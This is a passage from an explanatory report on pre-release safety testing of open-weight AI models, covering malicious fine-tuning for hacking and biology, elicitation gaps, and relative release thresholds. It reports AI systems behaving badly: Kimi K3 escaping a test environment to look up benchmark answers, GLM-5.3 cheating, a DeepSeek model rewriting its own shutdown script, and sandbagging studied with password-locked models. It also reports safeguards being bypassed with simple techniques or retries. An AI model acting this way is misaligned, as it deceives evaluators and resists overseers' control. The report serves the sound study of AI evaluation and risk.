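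Wallace and colleagues explain the contrast by saying that the gains in biology came mostly from ending refusals and using the web better, neither of which could help much in hacking. The original model never refused the cybersecurity tests, and the trained model didn't try to browse in 74% of its attempts. Browsing produced useful information only 4% of the time. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands, mishandling tools and abandoning promising approaches too early.

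The team tried other ways to raise the hacking scores. They trained the model on successful runs from a stronger internal model and had it generate several possible next steps and choose among them. These methods added at most four percentage points. They also estimated the effect of repeated attempts with a modified pass@k formula, 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α), where the added exponent α accounts for attempts that repeat the same mistakes. On this estimate, the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. That may be feasible for a well-funded group searching published code for weaknesses, but someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system could hardly make that many attempts.

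Several features of the study could make the attacker look weaker than a real one. The scaffolds were simple, with little beyond a browser or a terminal, and the training sets were small and contained no real examples of previously unknown software flaws. The team also did not retrain the model on the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of its original training data. The ranges were also a coarse measure, because a model that couldn't finish an attack scored 0% even if it had improved on the separate steps.

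Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the three rival open-weight models. This understates what those models could do and makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison, so it doesn't weaken the conclusion that the release added little. But the study cannot show how dangerous the open-weight models already released could become, which matters for the team's warning that a series of small steps might carry open models over the line.

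### Larger gains in other studies

Other researchers report far larger gains in hacking. In *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges* (2025), a model solved 35% of new cryptography challenges within eight attempts before reinforcement learning and 88% after it. According to *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026), the open-weight Qwen3-32B completed 72.72% of a penetration-testing benchmark after training on 1,000 walkthroughs, more than double its earlier score. The survey also describes a specialised model with 7 billion parameters that beat a general one with 70 billion on a test of reasoning about such attacks. It finds that training with checkable rewards gives the strongest gains.

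The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) reports more modest gains from reward training of 5.8 and 9.7 percentage points on two tests of analysing security threats, with small losses elsewhere.

These findings are compatible with OpenAI's. The models with the largest gains probably had more room to improve, since gpt-oss had already been trained extensively to use tools and work through long tasks. The cryptography tests also resembled the training more closely, because a single program generated both the practice and test questions from 50 types of algorithm. OpenAI trained its model on easier challenges and tested it on professional ones. Researchers are also less likely to publish a training run that achieved nothing. Most plausibly, narrow training helps a lot with narrow tasks and much less with a long attack that depends on general competence.

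### Data, expertise and cost

Casper and colleagues leave open whether the difficulty of obtaining training data could hold attackers back. In hacking, it probably can't for long, because other open-weight models can supply the data. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025) describes training smaller Qwen3 models on 486 successful runs by two open-weight models, Qwen3-Coder and DeepSeek-V3. Each new release can therefore produce better training data for models already released. The practical effect may be limited, since an attacker could use the stronger model directly, but a smaller model is cheaper to run and easier to keep on a private machine.

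Further training is harder in biology because few people can write good examples and no program can check the results of laboratory work. Wallace and colleagues note that assembling some of their biology data took more expertise than a novice would probably have. Filtering hazardous material out of the original training data can add to the difficulty, although AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) warns that this protection may not withstand fine-tuning.

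Expertise also affects how well the training works. In *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026), changing how reasoning was presented in the training examples raised a small model's success rate from 58.2% to 73.2%, before any reward training.

Published computing costs are mostly far below OpenAI's assumed budget. Researchers measure them in processor-hours, meaning one specialised AI processor running for an hour. The experiment by Wei and colleagues described earlier cost less than $36 for eight such hours, or at most $4.50 an hour. At that rate:

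- The reward-training runs in *Is it RL or Data?* (2026), which took 15.5 and 27.1 processor-hours, would cost about $70 and $120.
- The runs on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters in *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs* (2026), at 240 to 288 processor-hours each, would cost about $1,100 to $1,300.
- The main reward-training stage for two Cantonese-language models in *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), the larger with 30 billion parameters, would cost about $11,000. It took 2,472 processor-hours, including failed attempts.

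A budget of $1 million would buy about 90 times as much computing as the Cantonese project used for that stage. These comparisons are rough because processors differ in price and gpt-oss-120b is larger than any of these models, and they leave out staff and data costs. But they suggest that a university group or a small company could afford useful reward training, even if it could not match OpenAI's methods.

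Reward training takes more computing than other kinds of fine-tuning because the model has to generate so many attempts. In the Cantonese project, generation took more than 80% of the reward-training time, and the successful runs alone used five times as much computing as all the project's other training stages combined. Fine-tuning a model on its own correct answers takes less computing and can provide part of the benefit. *Is it RL or Data?* reports that models trained this way scored 90.9% to 91.9% on a test of school mathematics, compared with 88.0% for the original model and 92.7% to 93.3% after reward training.

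### Whether the gpt-oss result still holds

Specialised training by a capable team added little to gpt-oss's hacking ability, and the studies since August 2025 give no strong reason to doubt that finding. The larger gains elsewhere were in other models and on narrower tests. A better scaffold or more varied data might still raise gpt-oss's scores.

The result is much less reassuring about newer models, because they start from a higher level. In Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), gpt-oss-120b solved 11 of the 40 Cybench hacking challenges, given ten attempts of up to 15 minutes at each. In experiments by Kassianik and colleagues, DeepSeek v4 Flash succeeded in 86.3% of single runs on almost the same set. The scaffolds and limits differed, but the gap is many times larger than any gain OpenAI got from fine-tuning. Newer models can also chain steps together. Pogorelec (2026)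 reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that GLM-5.3 succeeded at multistage attacks in tests by the security company Irregular.

OpenAI's gpt-oss did not surpass o3 overall even after malicious training, but this is little reassurance about the leading open-weight models of 2026. On AISI's cyberattack tasks, those models already match hosted models newer than o3 without any malicious training. A small gain also matters more when a model starts close to the line. On the invented scale used earlier, four extra points would take a model from 58 to 62, over the line of 60, but would leave a model that scores 40 far below it.

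Few developers have published a comparable test. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning before release. Thinking Machines has since reported it for Inkling, but describes training the models to comply with requests, not to become better at hacking or biology. Meta left malicious fine-tuning out of its assessment of Code World Model, an open-weight programming model, because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. This is a weak reason, because one expert can publish a modified model for everyone else to download. Meta said it intended to explore such tests in future.

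The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls worst-case testing under adversarial fine-tuning necessary before an open release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also includes such testing in any worst-case assessment, but adds that it is still unclear how to estimate the worst case rigorously. A developer has to decide how skilled an attacker to assume, how much to spend and when to stop training, and each choice affects how far below the line the model appears to be.

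## When the first test measured too little

A model sometimes scores higher after release because the first testers failed to elicit everything it could already do, rather than because of a new scaffold or further training. Closing this elicitation gap changes the estimate of the model's capabilities without changing the model itself.

A score depends on how the test is set up as well as on the model. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) lists four inputs besides the model: the elicitation procedure, the scoring rule, the assumed attacker, and the way testers sample the model's answers. Changing any of them can change the score even when the weights stay the same. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), METR found that on certain agentic tasks, differences in elicitation mattered much more than differences between model versions.

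### Telling a poor measurement from a real gain

When a model scores higher on a later test, the first test measured too little if its testers could have reached that score with the methods, data and money available at the time. Otherwise, the model has gained ability.

When a better prompt raises a model's score, the earlier test usually measured too little. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, found a small example with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. For mathematics tests, Z.ai supplies a prompt that asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence level. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that scores were 5–10% lower without it. A tester who didn't know about the prompt would have underestimated the model, as would one who could have used a larger token budget but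 didn't.

A light fine-tune is harder to classify. If a model fails a task but succeeds after training on 50 worked examples, the examples may have taught it the method, or they may only have shown it what kind of answer to give. Under Li and Liu's criterion, the ability was already present if the original model could produce it within a realistic number of attempts. Testers can also train a model that lacks the ability on the same 50 examples. If that model improves just as much, the examples probably taught the skill. But if anyone could have assembled those examples before release, the distinction makes little difference to the decision, since the developer should have tried the fine-tune either way.

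A better result on a retest is easy to explain when the model has new weights, but news reports can obscure that change. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) retested Anthropic's hosted model Claude Mythos Preview, and it completed a simulated attack called "Cooling Tower" that no model had finished before. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that the institute was testing a newer version of the model, so the result doesn't show that the first test was wrong.

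The same applies to Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. It solved 81% of tasks on Moonshot's own test of exploiting software flaws, compared with 33.3% for its predecessor, Kimi K3. Moonshot had trained K3 much further between the two versions, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), so K3's original score is still valid.

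### Why a test gives a lower bound

OpenAI treats its own elicitation as a lower bound on a model's capability, and *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) applies the same rule to any developer's evaluation. A model that fails a task may still be able to do it under other conditions.

The rule assumes that the successes are genuine. Constantin notes that in August 2026 Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment and looked up a benchmark's answers online. A score obtained that way is too high. Developers can also overrate their own models. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a private programming benchmark. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds it unclear whether tests in chemistry and biology overestimate or underestimate the risk, partly because they usually examine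 a single tool, while a real project might combine several.

The simplest cause of an underestimate is too few attempts. If a model fails all ten of its independent attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence level, because a model with that rate would fail all ten about 5% of the time (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05). After 100 failures with no successes, the upper limit falls to about 3%. These limits apply only to the prompt, tools and token budget that the testers used.

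Token caps and weak tools lower a model's scores, and extra attempts cannot reveal the problem. CAISI acknowledges that its results on one software benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', and thinks this is probably due to differences in prompts, scaffolds and token budgets. It reproduced two of Z.ai's published results for GLM-5.2 to check its own set-up for mistakes.

Refusals can make a test useless. The non-profit SaferAI could not finish its hacking benchmark on the hosted Claude Opus 4.7 because the model refused so consistently, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks. CAISI had the outer filters on the US models switched off but left every model's trained refusals in place. This probably had little effect on the accuracy of GLM-5.2's hacking results, since the model did not refuse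 to develop exploits, but leaving refusals in place could hide a lot of capability in a model that refuses more.

A model might also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that testers cannot rule this out by watching behaviour. A model that detects every distinction its evaluator detects can give exactly the same answers as a model that lacks the ability. Trying harder to elicit the ability doesn't help, although an evaluator that detects finer distinctions might. Inferring inability from behaviour alone therefore assumes that the model cooperates.

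Taken to its limit, this reasoning would mean that no test could ever support releasing weights. But a failure does count as evidence if the test would probably have revealed the ability. Let q₁ be the chance that one attempt brings out the ability in a model that has it, and q₀ the chance that a model without it appears to succeed. By Bayes' rule, n independent failures multiply the odds that the model has the ability by:

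((1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀))ⁿ

If q₀ is zero and q₁ is 0.5, five failures divide the odds by 32. If q₁ is only 0.01, five failures lower them by about 5%, which is almost no evidence.

Testers can estimate q₁ only with a positive control, a reference model known to have the ability. In OpenAI's cyber range tests for gpt-oss, every model scored 0% without hints, so none could serve as a control. Those zeros are hard to interpret because nobody had shown that a model could succeed in that set-up. A control can also mislead, because the target model may behave differently when it infers that it is being evaluated. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* points out that a failure is then weaker evidence than the formula suggests.

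### Planting a hidden ability

Researchers can make their own positive control by hiding an ability in a model and checking whether testers can recover it. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) describes an early version, in which researchers trained models to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the full ability without it. Fine-tuning on a few good worked examples was often enough, and reinforcement learning often worked when no examples were available.

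That success may not carry over to abilities that are hidden by accident. Password training leaves the strong behaviour easy to recover with fine-tuning. An ordinary model might never attempt the strong behaviour, and then reinforcement learning has nothing to reward.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) turned the experiment into a contest between two teams. The first team submitted five models. Three were ordinary, and two, Cedar and Oak, underperformed unless given a password, Cedar on a broad range of tasks and Oak on a narrow one. The second team, which didn't have the passwords, could not reliably flag the cases where a model scored at least 10 percentage points below its real ability.

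Training on a single correct demonstration consistently restored the two models' full performance, but it sometimes improved the ordinary models too, so a jump after training doesn't prove that a model was hiding ability. This is a serious problem for someone trying to catch a deceptive model. It is less serious for a developer about to publish weights, because outsiders can train the model too, and the higher score is therefore the relevant one whatever caused the jump.

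More recent work makes the hidden ability harder to recover. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) argues that if almost any method can recover a planted ability, success mostly shows that the ability was poorly hidden. The researchers trained models in stages, including one to resist prompting and another to resist further training. They also had to make sure the ability survived, because otherwise testers would be searching for something the model no longer had.

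*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes how testers can recover part of a model's hidden ability without a password, examples or training. They write the opening words of the model's answer and let it continue, a technique called prefilling. They then compare the model's internal activity with and without the prefill to find the components that may be involved in the concealment. One of the two test models is meant to resist this, because its training altered its internal representations as well as its answers.

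These experiments measure how well testers recover abilities that someone hid on purpose, not how often released models hide abilities unprompted. Fine-tuning has recovered more of the hidden abilities than prompting has, so a developer who tests an open-weight model only with prompts is using the weaker method.

### AISI's comparison in July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute has published the most detailed comparison of open-weight and hosted models' hacking abilities. It tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, each of which may have been the best open-weight model at hacking when it was released.

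The first part used 70 narrow tasks, each testing a specific skill such as cryptography, attacking websites or working out what a compiled program does. The institute rated 18 of them as suitable for a technical person with little security experience, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for a practitioner and 8 for an expert. Each model had five attempts per task, of up to 2.5 million tokens each. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, released four months earlier, at all four difficulty levels. DeepSeek V4-Pro was comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier.

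The second part was "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a simulated company network with about 20 machines. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, which put it level with Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a leading hacking model. AISI could not tell whether the models stalled because they lacked a hacking skill or because they lost track of a long plan. It gave this comparison less weight than the narrow tasks because it had only a few simulated networks.

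AISI based its estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag on these results. The earlier estimate of six to ten months came from internal tests of models released between January and September 2025. The newer estimate rests mainly on two models, so one early or late release could shift it noticeably.

AISI thinks it probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it didn't tune its set-up to them. If so, the true lag was a little shorter, unless the hosted models were underestimated just as much. Two other possible causes of error look small. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some tasks, mainly ones on analysing compiled programs, but a few repeat attempts got past the refusals. AISI also repeated the narrow tests with its full set of 96 tasks and a limit of 50 million tokens, and each open-weight model still matched the same hosted ones. Neither check would reveal an unsuitable scaffold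 or prompt.

Equal token limits also don't account for large differences in price. At the developers' advertised rates, a full run on the network cost about $85 for either Opus model, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. Someone with $85 could run DeepSeek V4-Pro about 71 times. The extra runs would help if its failures were partly bad luck, but not if it got stuck at the same step every time.

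### Kimi K3 and later models

AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 later that month, shortly before Moonshot was due to publish its weights. CAISI calls the results preliminary because the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests the two institutes could run. One test they ran was ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in exploiting 41 real flaws in the software that runs web code in Chrome. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the exact averages.

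| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Flaws exploited to the most severe level, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Average step reached in "The Last Ones", out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten runs. That success can't be inferred from its average of 17 steps, but it is enough to show that the model can carry out such an attack. If the institutes had made only five of those runs, chosen at random, they would have had a 50% chance of missing it. The network had no active defenders, and the model started with access to it.

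Small differences between these scores may not be meaningful. When CAISI assessed GLM-5.2 on its own earlier in July, the model scored 21.4% on ExploitBench, three points lower than in the joint evaluation. The developer had not released a new version, so the difference comes from the testing or from chance.

Poor elicitation could explain part of the gap between Kimi K3 and the US models, but the gap is far too large for it to be the whole explanation. The Decoder suggests that K3 has a real weakness. A US official has accused Moonshot of training K3 on the output of Anthropic's models, whose filters block advanced hacking requests, so K3 may have had little hacking material to learn from. If that is right, better testing would not raise its score much.

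Later tests covered newer models, including Z.ai's GLM-5.3. It completed 3 of 13 multistage attacks at least once in tests by Irregular, the best result that company has recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, also tested GLM-5.3. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that the model can build complete exploits on its own, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 scores as high on an index compiled by the research group Epoch AI as the best hosted models did six to seven months earlier.

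In December, AISI compared Kimi K3.1 Pro with Anthropic's hosted Claude Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks. AISI concluded in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the lag had "broadly held" while openly available models had become more capable. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports the results for each network. On a small company network with basic protections, K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, where the attacker starts outside the network, K3.1 Pro succeeded once in ten attempts. Both models failed all 12 attempts on the hardest network, Zero Energy, which has no deliberately planted weakness.

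Those 12 failures are more informative than the zeros in OpenAI's gpt-oss study because they come with a positive control. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both hosted models succeeded in every completed run. K3.1 Pro is therefore very unlikely to be as capable as they are on this task, at least in AISI's set-up. Twelve failures are still compatible with a success rate of up to about 22%, and AISI tested Moonshot's release without modifying it.

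### Whether anyone has reclassified a released model

None of these later tests led a developer to reclassify a released open-weight model from below its capability line to above it. This is only weak evidence that the original judgements were right, because a model can be reclassified only if its developer has drawn a line. Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, according to The Next Web. AISI and CAISI report how a model compares with other models, and matching Claude Mythos 5 does not by itself show whether K3.1 Pro is above or below a threshold defined in words.

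Z.ai came close to addressing the question with GLM-5.3, but before release. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, it held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners evaluated the model, then published them. After release, a developer has less reason to look again, because it would be announcing that a model it cannot withdraw is dangerous. Reclassifying the model would still help defenders prepare for a stronger attacker and help the developer decide on its next model.

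*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* proposes that developers publish their results as lower bounds and disclose the conditions of each test. It also calls for funding so that independent testers can try elicitation that a developer cannot manage alone. Disclosure would make later disagreements easier to settle. If a developer disclosed its prompts, tools, token limits and number of attempts, a second team with a higher score could identify what it did differently and whether the developer could have done the same before release.

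## Lines set by comparison with other models

OpenAI, Thinking Machines and DeepSeek have all compared their models with existing ones as part of deciding whether to publish weights. They wanted to know the marginal risk, meaning how much risk a release adds. Better testing can correct a wrong score, but it can't stop a line set this way from moving. A developer could measure its model perfectly and still publish weights that it would have withheld a year earlier, because other developers had since published stronger models.

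### Why developers compare

Suppose the best open-weight model scores 40 for some dangerous ability on the invented scale used earlier, and a developer's new model also scores 40. Anyone planning an attack can already download the existing model, so keeping the new one private would prevent little harm. It would also deny researchers and companies any benefits of the new model.

A short formula makes the assumption behind this visible. Let B be the score of the most dangerous model that anyone can download, and x the score of the new one. If attackers always use the strongest model they can get, the ability within their reach is B before the release and the larger of B and x after it. The release adds:

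max(0, x − B)

A model that scores 40 or less adds nothing, and one that scores 43 adds three points.

Comparison with other models matters more for open-weight models than for hosted ones. Wallace and colleagues emphasized it more in judging gpt-oss than OpenAI had in its previous releases, because a developer has no meaningful way to intervene once the weights are public.

The formula doesn't account for models that have the same score but succeed at different tasks. If two models each complete 40 of 100 tasks and their successes are independent, an attacker who tries both will complete about 64. The second model adds 24 tasks, although the comparison of scores shows no increase. Models tend to share weaknesses, so the real addition is probably smaller, but it needn't be zero.

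The argument also applies to benefits. If an attacker can make do with the existing model, a hospital or a security team usually can too, so withholding the new one does them little harm. The case for publishing therefore depends on how the new model differs from the old one. It might, for example, handle another language well or run on cheaper hardware, and either difference could also help an attacker.

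Even so, comparing a model with others makes sense for a single release, because withholding a model that is no more dangerous than one already in circulation is unlikely to make the world much safer. The reasoning becomes a problem when developers apply it to one release after another.

### How the line rises without a rewrite

Suppose developers agree that a new model may exceed the strongest open-weight model by up to 5 points. The strongest one scores 40, and a model that reaches 60 can enable severe harm. Five premises are enough to carry the line past 60:

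1. Developers measure the 5 points from the strongest open-weight model available at the time.
2. Published weights stay in circulation, so this reference never falls.
3. Any new open-weight model that beats the reference becomes the next reference.
4. Developers keep publishing models that use up the allowance.
5. The danger level stays at 60, because it depends on how hard an attack is and how well people can defend against it, and not on what other models score.

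If every release uses the full allowance, the steps look like this:

| Release | Strongest open model beforehand | Highest score allowed | Total rise since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40 | 45 | 5 |
| Second | 45 | 50 | 10 |
| Third | 50 | 55 | 15 |
| Fourth | 55 | 60 | 20 |
| Fifth | 60 | 65 | 25 |

The fourth release reaches the danger level and the fifth passes it. Every developer has followed the same unchanged rule and can truthfully report that its model adds only 5 points. If the starting score is B₀, the allowance is m and the danger level is D, the reference reaches the danger level after (D − B₀) / m releases that each add the full allowance.

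A smaller allowance only delays this. With 2 points instead of 5, it takes ten releases. An allowance of zero would stop the rise if test scores had no errors, but they do. If a new model's true score is 43 and the developer measures 40, the model meets the rule and raises the true reference by three points. An error in the other direction doesn't cancel this out, because publishing a weaker model leaves the stronger one available. Wallace and colleagues report that some of their tests had confidence intervals several points wide, and that the hacking tests were especially noisy. An allowance of 5 points is barely larger than that.

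The rule also limits how much each release can raise the reference, but not how many releases can raise it in a year. One developer can raise it by 10 points a year by publishing two models. Five developers that each publish two models a year and build on one another's releases can raise it by 50.

Developers that never adopted the rule can also move the line. If one of them publishes a model that scores 58, the limit for everyone else rises to 63, so in effect the least cautious developer sets the line. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, describes a similar case. Within weeks of OpenAI's release of gpt-oss, DeepSeek and Alibaba published open-weight models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations. A later developer would have had to include both models in its comparison, though the lack of comparable evaluations doesn't show that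 either was dangerous.

The fourth and fifth premises are the most open to challenge. Progress in AI could slow, although the best open-weight models have so far stayed within months of hosted models, which were also improving. Developers might also make models better in general without making them more dangerous. Thinking Machines suspects this is possible in biology, where much of the hazardous knowledge comes from specific experimental findings that a developer could leave out of the training data. It calls this an open research question, since a capable model might work out the omitted findings.

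The danger level can also rise if defences improve. If better defences add 2 points to it with each release, the gap closes by 3 points at a time instead of 5, and the seventh release is the first to cross, with a score of 75 against a danger level of 74. If defences add 5 points or more each time, no release crosses. Thinking Machines relies partly on this possibility when it argues that a model held back today may become less risky later. But a rule based only on other models' scores would allow the same releases whether or not defences had improved.

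Relative lines did not necessarily cause the recent increases in open-weight models' abilities. Several developers published strong models without stating any line, and would probably have done so whether or not relative lines existed. But a relative line would not have stopped a rise made of small enough steps. It could still block a sudden jump, such as a release that scores 70 when the best existing model scores 40, and so give defenders more time.

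### What OpenAI and Thinking Machines concluded

OpenAI judged gpt-oss by both an absolute and a relative standard. It asked whether the model reached the High threshold, and even the version trained for misuse scored below the hosted o3 on most tests. It also asked how much more capable the model was than the models people could already download.

Wallace and colleagues compared the released version of gpt-oss, without web browsing, with other open-weight models, because this setup most closely matched how they had tested the others. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the same level. To estimate what a rival model might do with better tools, they also tested Perplexity Deep Research, a hosted product that appears to run on DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. They concluded that gpt-oss might add a small amount of new biological capability but did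 not significantly advance the frontier.

This means accepting a small step, and they recognised the risk. They warned that developers should consider absolute as well as marginal risk, because otherwise a series of open-weight releases could raise the frontier to high or critical levels "even without any clear step change improvements". They also thought that if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open models might eventually reach OpenAI's High threshold.

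The warning is an argument about future releases, which a study of one model could not test. But it follows from the arithmetic above. The team behind it had just found its own model's marginal risk to be small, so the warning is hard to dismiss as an objection from people who oppose open weights.

Özcan and colleagues at the think tank Centre for Future Generations criticise OpenAI's comparison as resting on "a moving target", tied to the company's own framework and made without external oversight. The "moving target" criticism is fair for the comparison with rival models but not for the decision as a whole, because OpenAI also required gpt-oss to stay below High, which is an absolute line. The criticism about oversight is stronger because, although SecureBio ran some of the tests with OpenAI and outsiders commented on the work, OpenAI made the decision alone.

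In July 2026, Thinking Machines relied more heavily on comparison when it released the weights of Inkling and Inkling-Small. Neither was among the most capable models, so the company mainly asked whether publishing them would add "material incremental risk" beyond existing open-weight models. It considered a finding that a model doesn't advance the dangerous frontier "important but not sufficient", so it also examined whether Inkling might make harmful abilities easier to use because it accepts images and sound, adapts easily to new tasks, or is more accessible.

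The company's own tests covered three areas:

- In weapons-related science and hacking, they measured what the models knew and whether they could apply it in realistic settings.
- A broader set covered requests for harmful content and misuse of tools.
- The third presented harmful requests alongside harmless ones that looked similar, in 17 languages and in text, images and audio.

In each area, the two models performed in line with other open-weight models. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before release. FAR.AI examined weapons and hacking, while Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and awareness of being tested. Scale AI and Handshake AI covered general misuse and conversations with vulnerable people. None found abilities that would meaningfully raise real-world risk beyond what existing open-weight models allow. Where safeguards were the relevant question, none found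 them meaningfully weaker than those of existing open-weight models.

This is good evidence about marginal risk at release, and the tests covered a wide range. But much of the standard could shift as other models change. If most open-weight models have weak safeguards, a new one with equally weak safeguards will pass. Thinking Machines also noted that defenders were already dealing with models at or above Inkling's level. Under a purely relative rule, a developer could say much the same before releasing each slightly more capable model, however capable existing models had become.

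The finding on ease of use is less convincing. The company concluded that its models did not meaningfully broaden access to dangerous abilities because people could already download comparable or stronger models. That shows Inkling was no stronger than existing models, but it could still have been easier to run or adapt.

Thinking Machines presented its method as subject to change, since it expects the balance to shift as its models approach the frontier. It left open what change in capability or accessibility should halt a release. It also favours releasing models in stages, starting with monitored access and publishing the weights only if the evidence supports it. Staging lets a developer notice problems while it can still withdraw the model, but it doesn't settle how much danger is acceptable when the weights are published.

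### DeepSeek's three tiers

DeepSeek, the Hangzhou company behind the V4 models discussed earlier, has made comparison a formal procedure. On 3 December 2026 it published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risk. By the next day the document had disappeared from its website, according to *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网). Other people had saved copies. The removal leaves some doubt about whether DeepSeek will keep the policy in this form.

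DeepSeek says in the summary that it remains committed to open weights. It treats publishing weights and offering a hosted service as separate decisions, so clearing a model for one does not clear it for the other, as ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) explains. The policy covers four kinds of risk:

- **Cyberattacks** include a model's ability to carry out large-scale attacks.
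- **Chemical and biological risks** arise if a model makes it easier to design, develop, obtain, release, spread or use a weapon.
- **Harmful manipulation** means persuading or deceiving large numbers of people, or influencing people who make high-stakes decisions.
- **Loss of control** means that people can no longer reliably guide, modify or shut down a model.

In each domain, DeepSeek asks what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available for that form of release reduce the risk to an acceptable level. It asks about tendency separately because a model that can deceive people may not tend to do so. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, a report for the business news outlet Yicai, writes that DeepSeek also considers the resources a model can draw on and the setting in which people use it.

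Before publishing any weights, DeepSeek tests the model in all four domains without the filters that surround its hosted service. Testing only the hosted service can miss much of what a model does without those filters. DeepSeek commissioned the safety organisation Concordia AI to evaluate its model DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813. ChinaTechNews reports that in the evaluation, published in late November, the model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of cases without the provider's safeguards and in 12% with them.

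Testing a model with its filters off is weaker than OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning, because it leaves the model's trained refusals in place. If DeepSeek only switches off the filters, it may place a model in too low a tier.

DeepSeek sets the tiers by comparing the model with the strongest downloadable models and the leading hosted ones. It makes the comparison separately for each domain and ignores the overall ranking, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). This is sensible because a model that is average overall could still lead in one dangerous ability.

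| Tier | Level in a risk domain | Conditions for publishing the weights | What moves the boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Routine assessment | New open-weight models raise the upper limit |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the hosted frontier | Red-line analysis, plus three further conditions | Open-weight models move the lower limit and hosted models the upper one |
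| L3 | At or above the hosted frontier | Red-line analysis must show a documented safety margin, and the ethics committee must approve | Hosted models move the entry point, but the margin runs from the red lines |

*刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, by the Chinese technology journalist 程 (2026), gives three conditions for L2. DeepSeek must apply its listed safeguards strictly and prioritize those that keep working after release. It must complete the tests without service-level safeguards and consider releasing the model in stages. It must also get explicit approval from its AI ethics committee.

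Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* reports that the committee must have at least seven members, drawn from management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and may invite outside experts. Some of these people have a stake in getting models released. But ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek requires the teams that evaluate safety to be organisationally independent of those that manage releases.

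DeepSeek will not release a model if it judges the remaining risk unacceptable. 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026), from the Chinese portal ifeng, lists its options as pausing the release, switching to another version of the model, or removing the dangerous ability. The ban on publishing L3 weights is therefore conditional. DeepSeek can still release the weights of a model that matches the best hosted systems if it finds the model far enough from the red lines.

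### Which parts of the policy move

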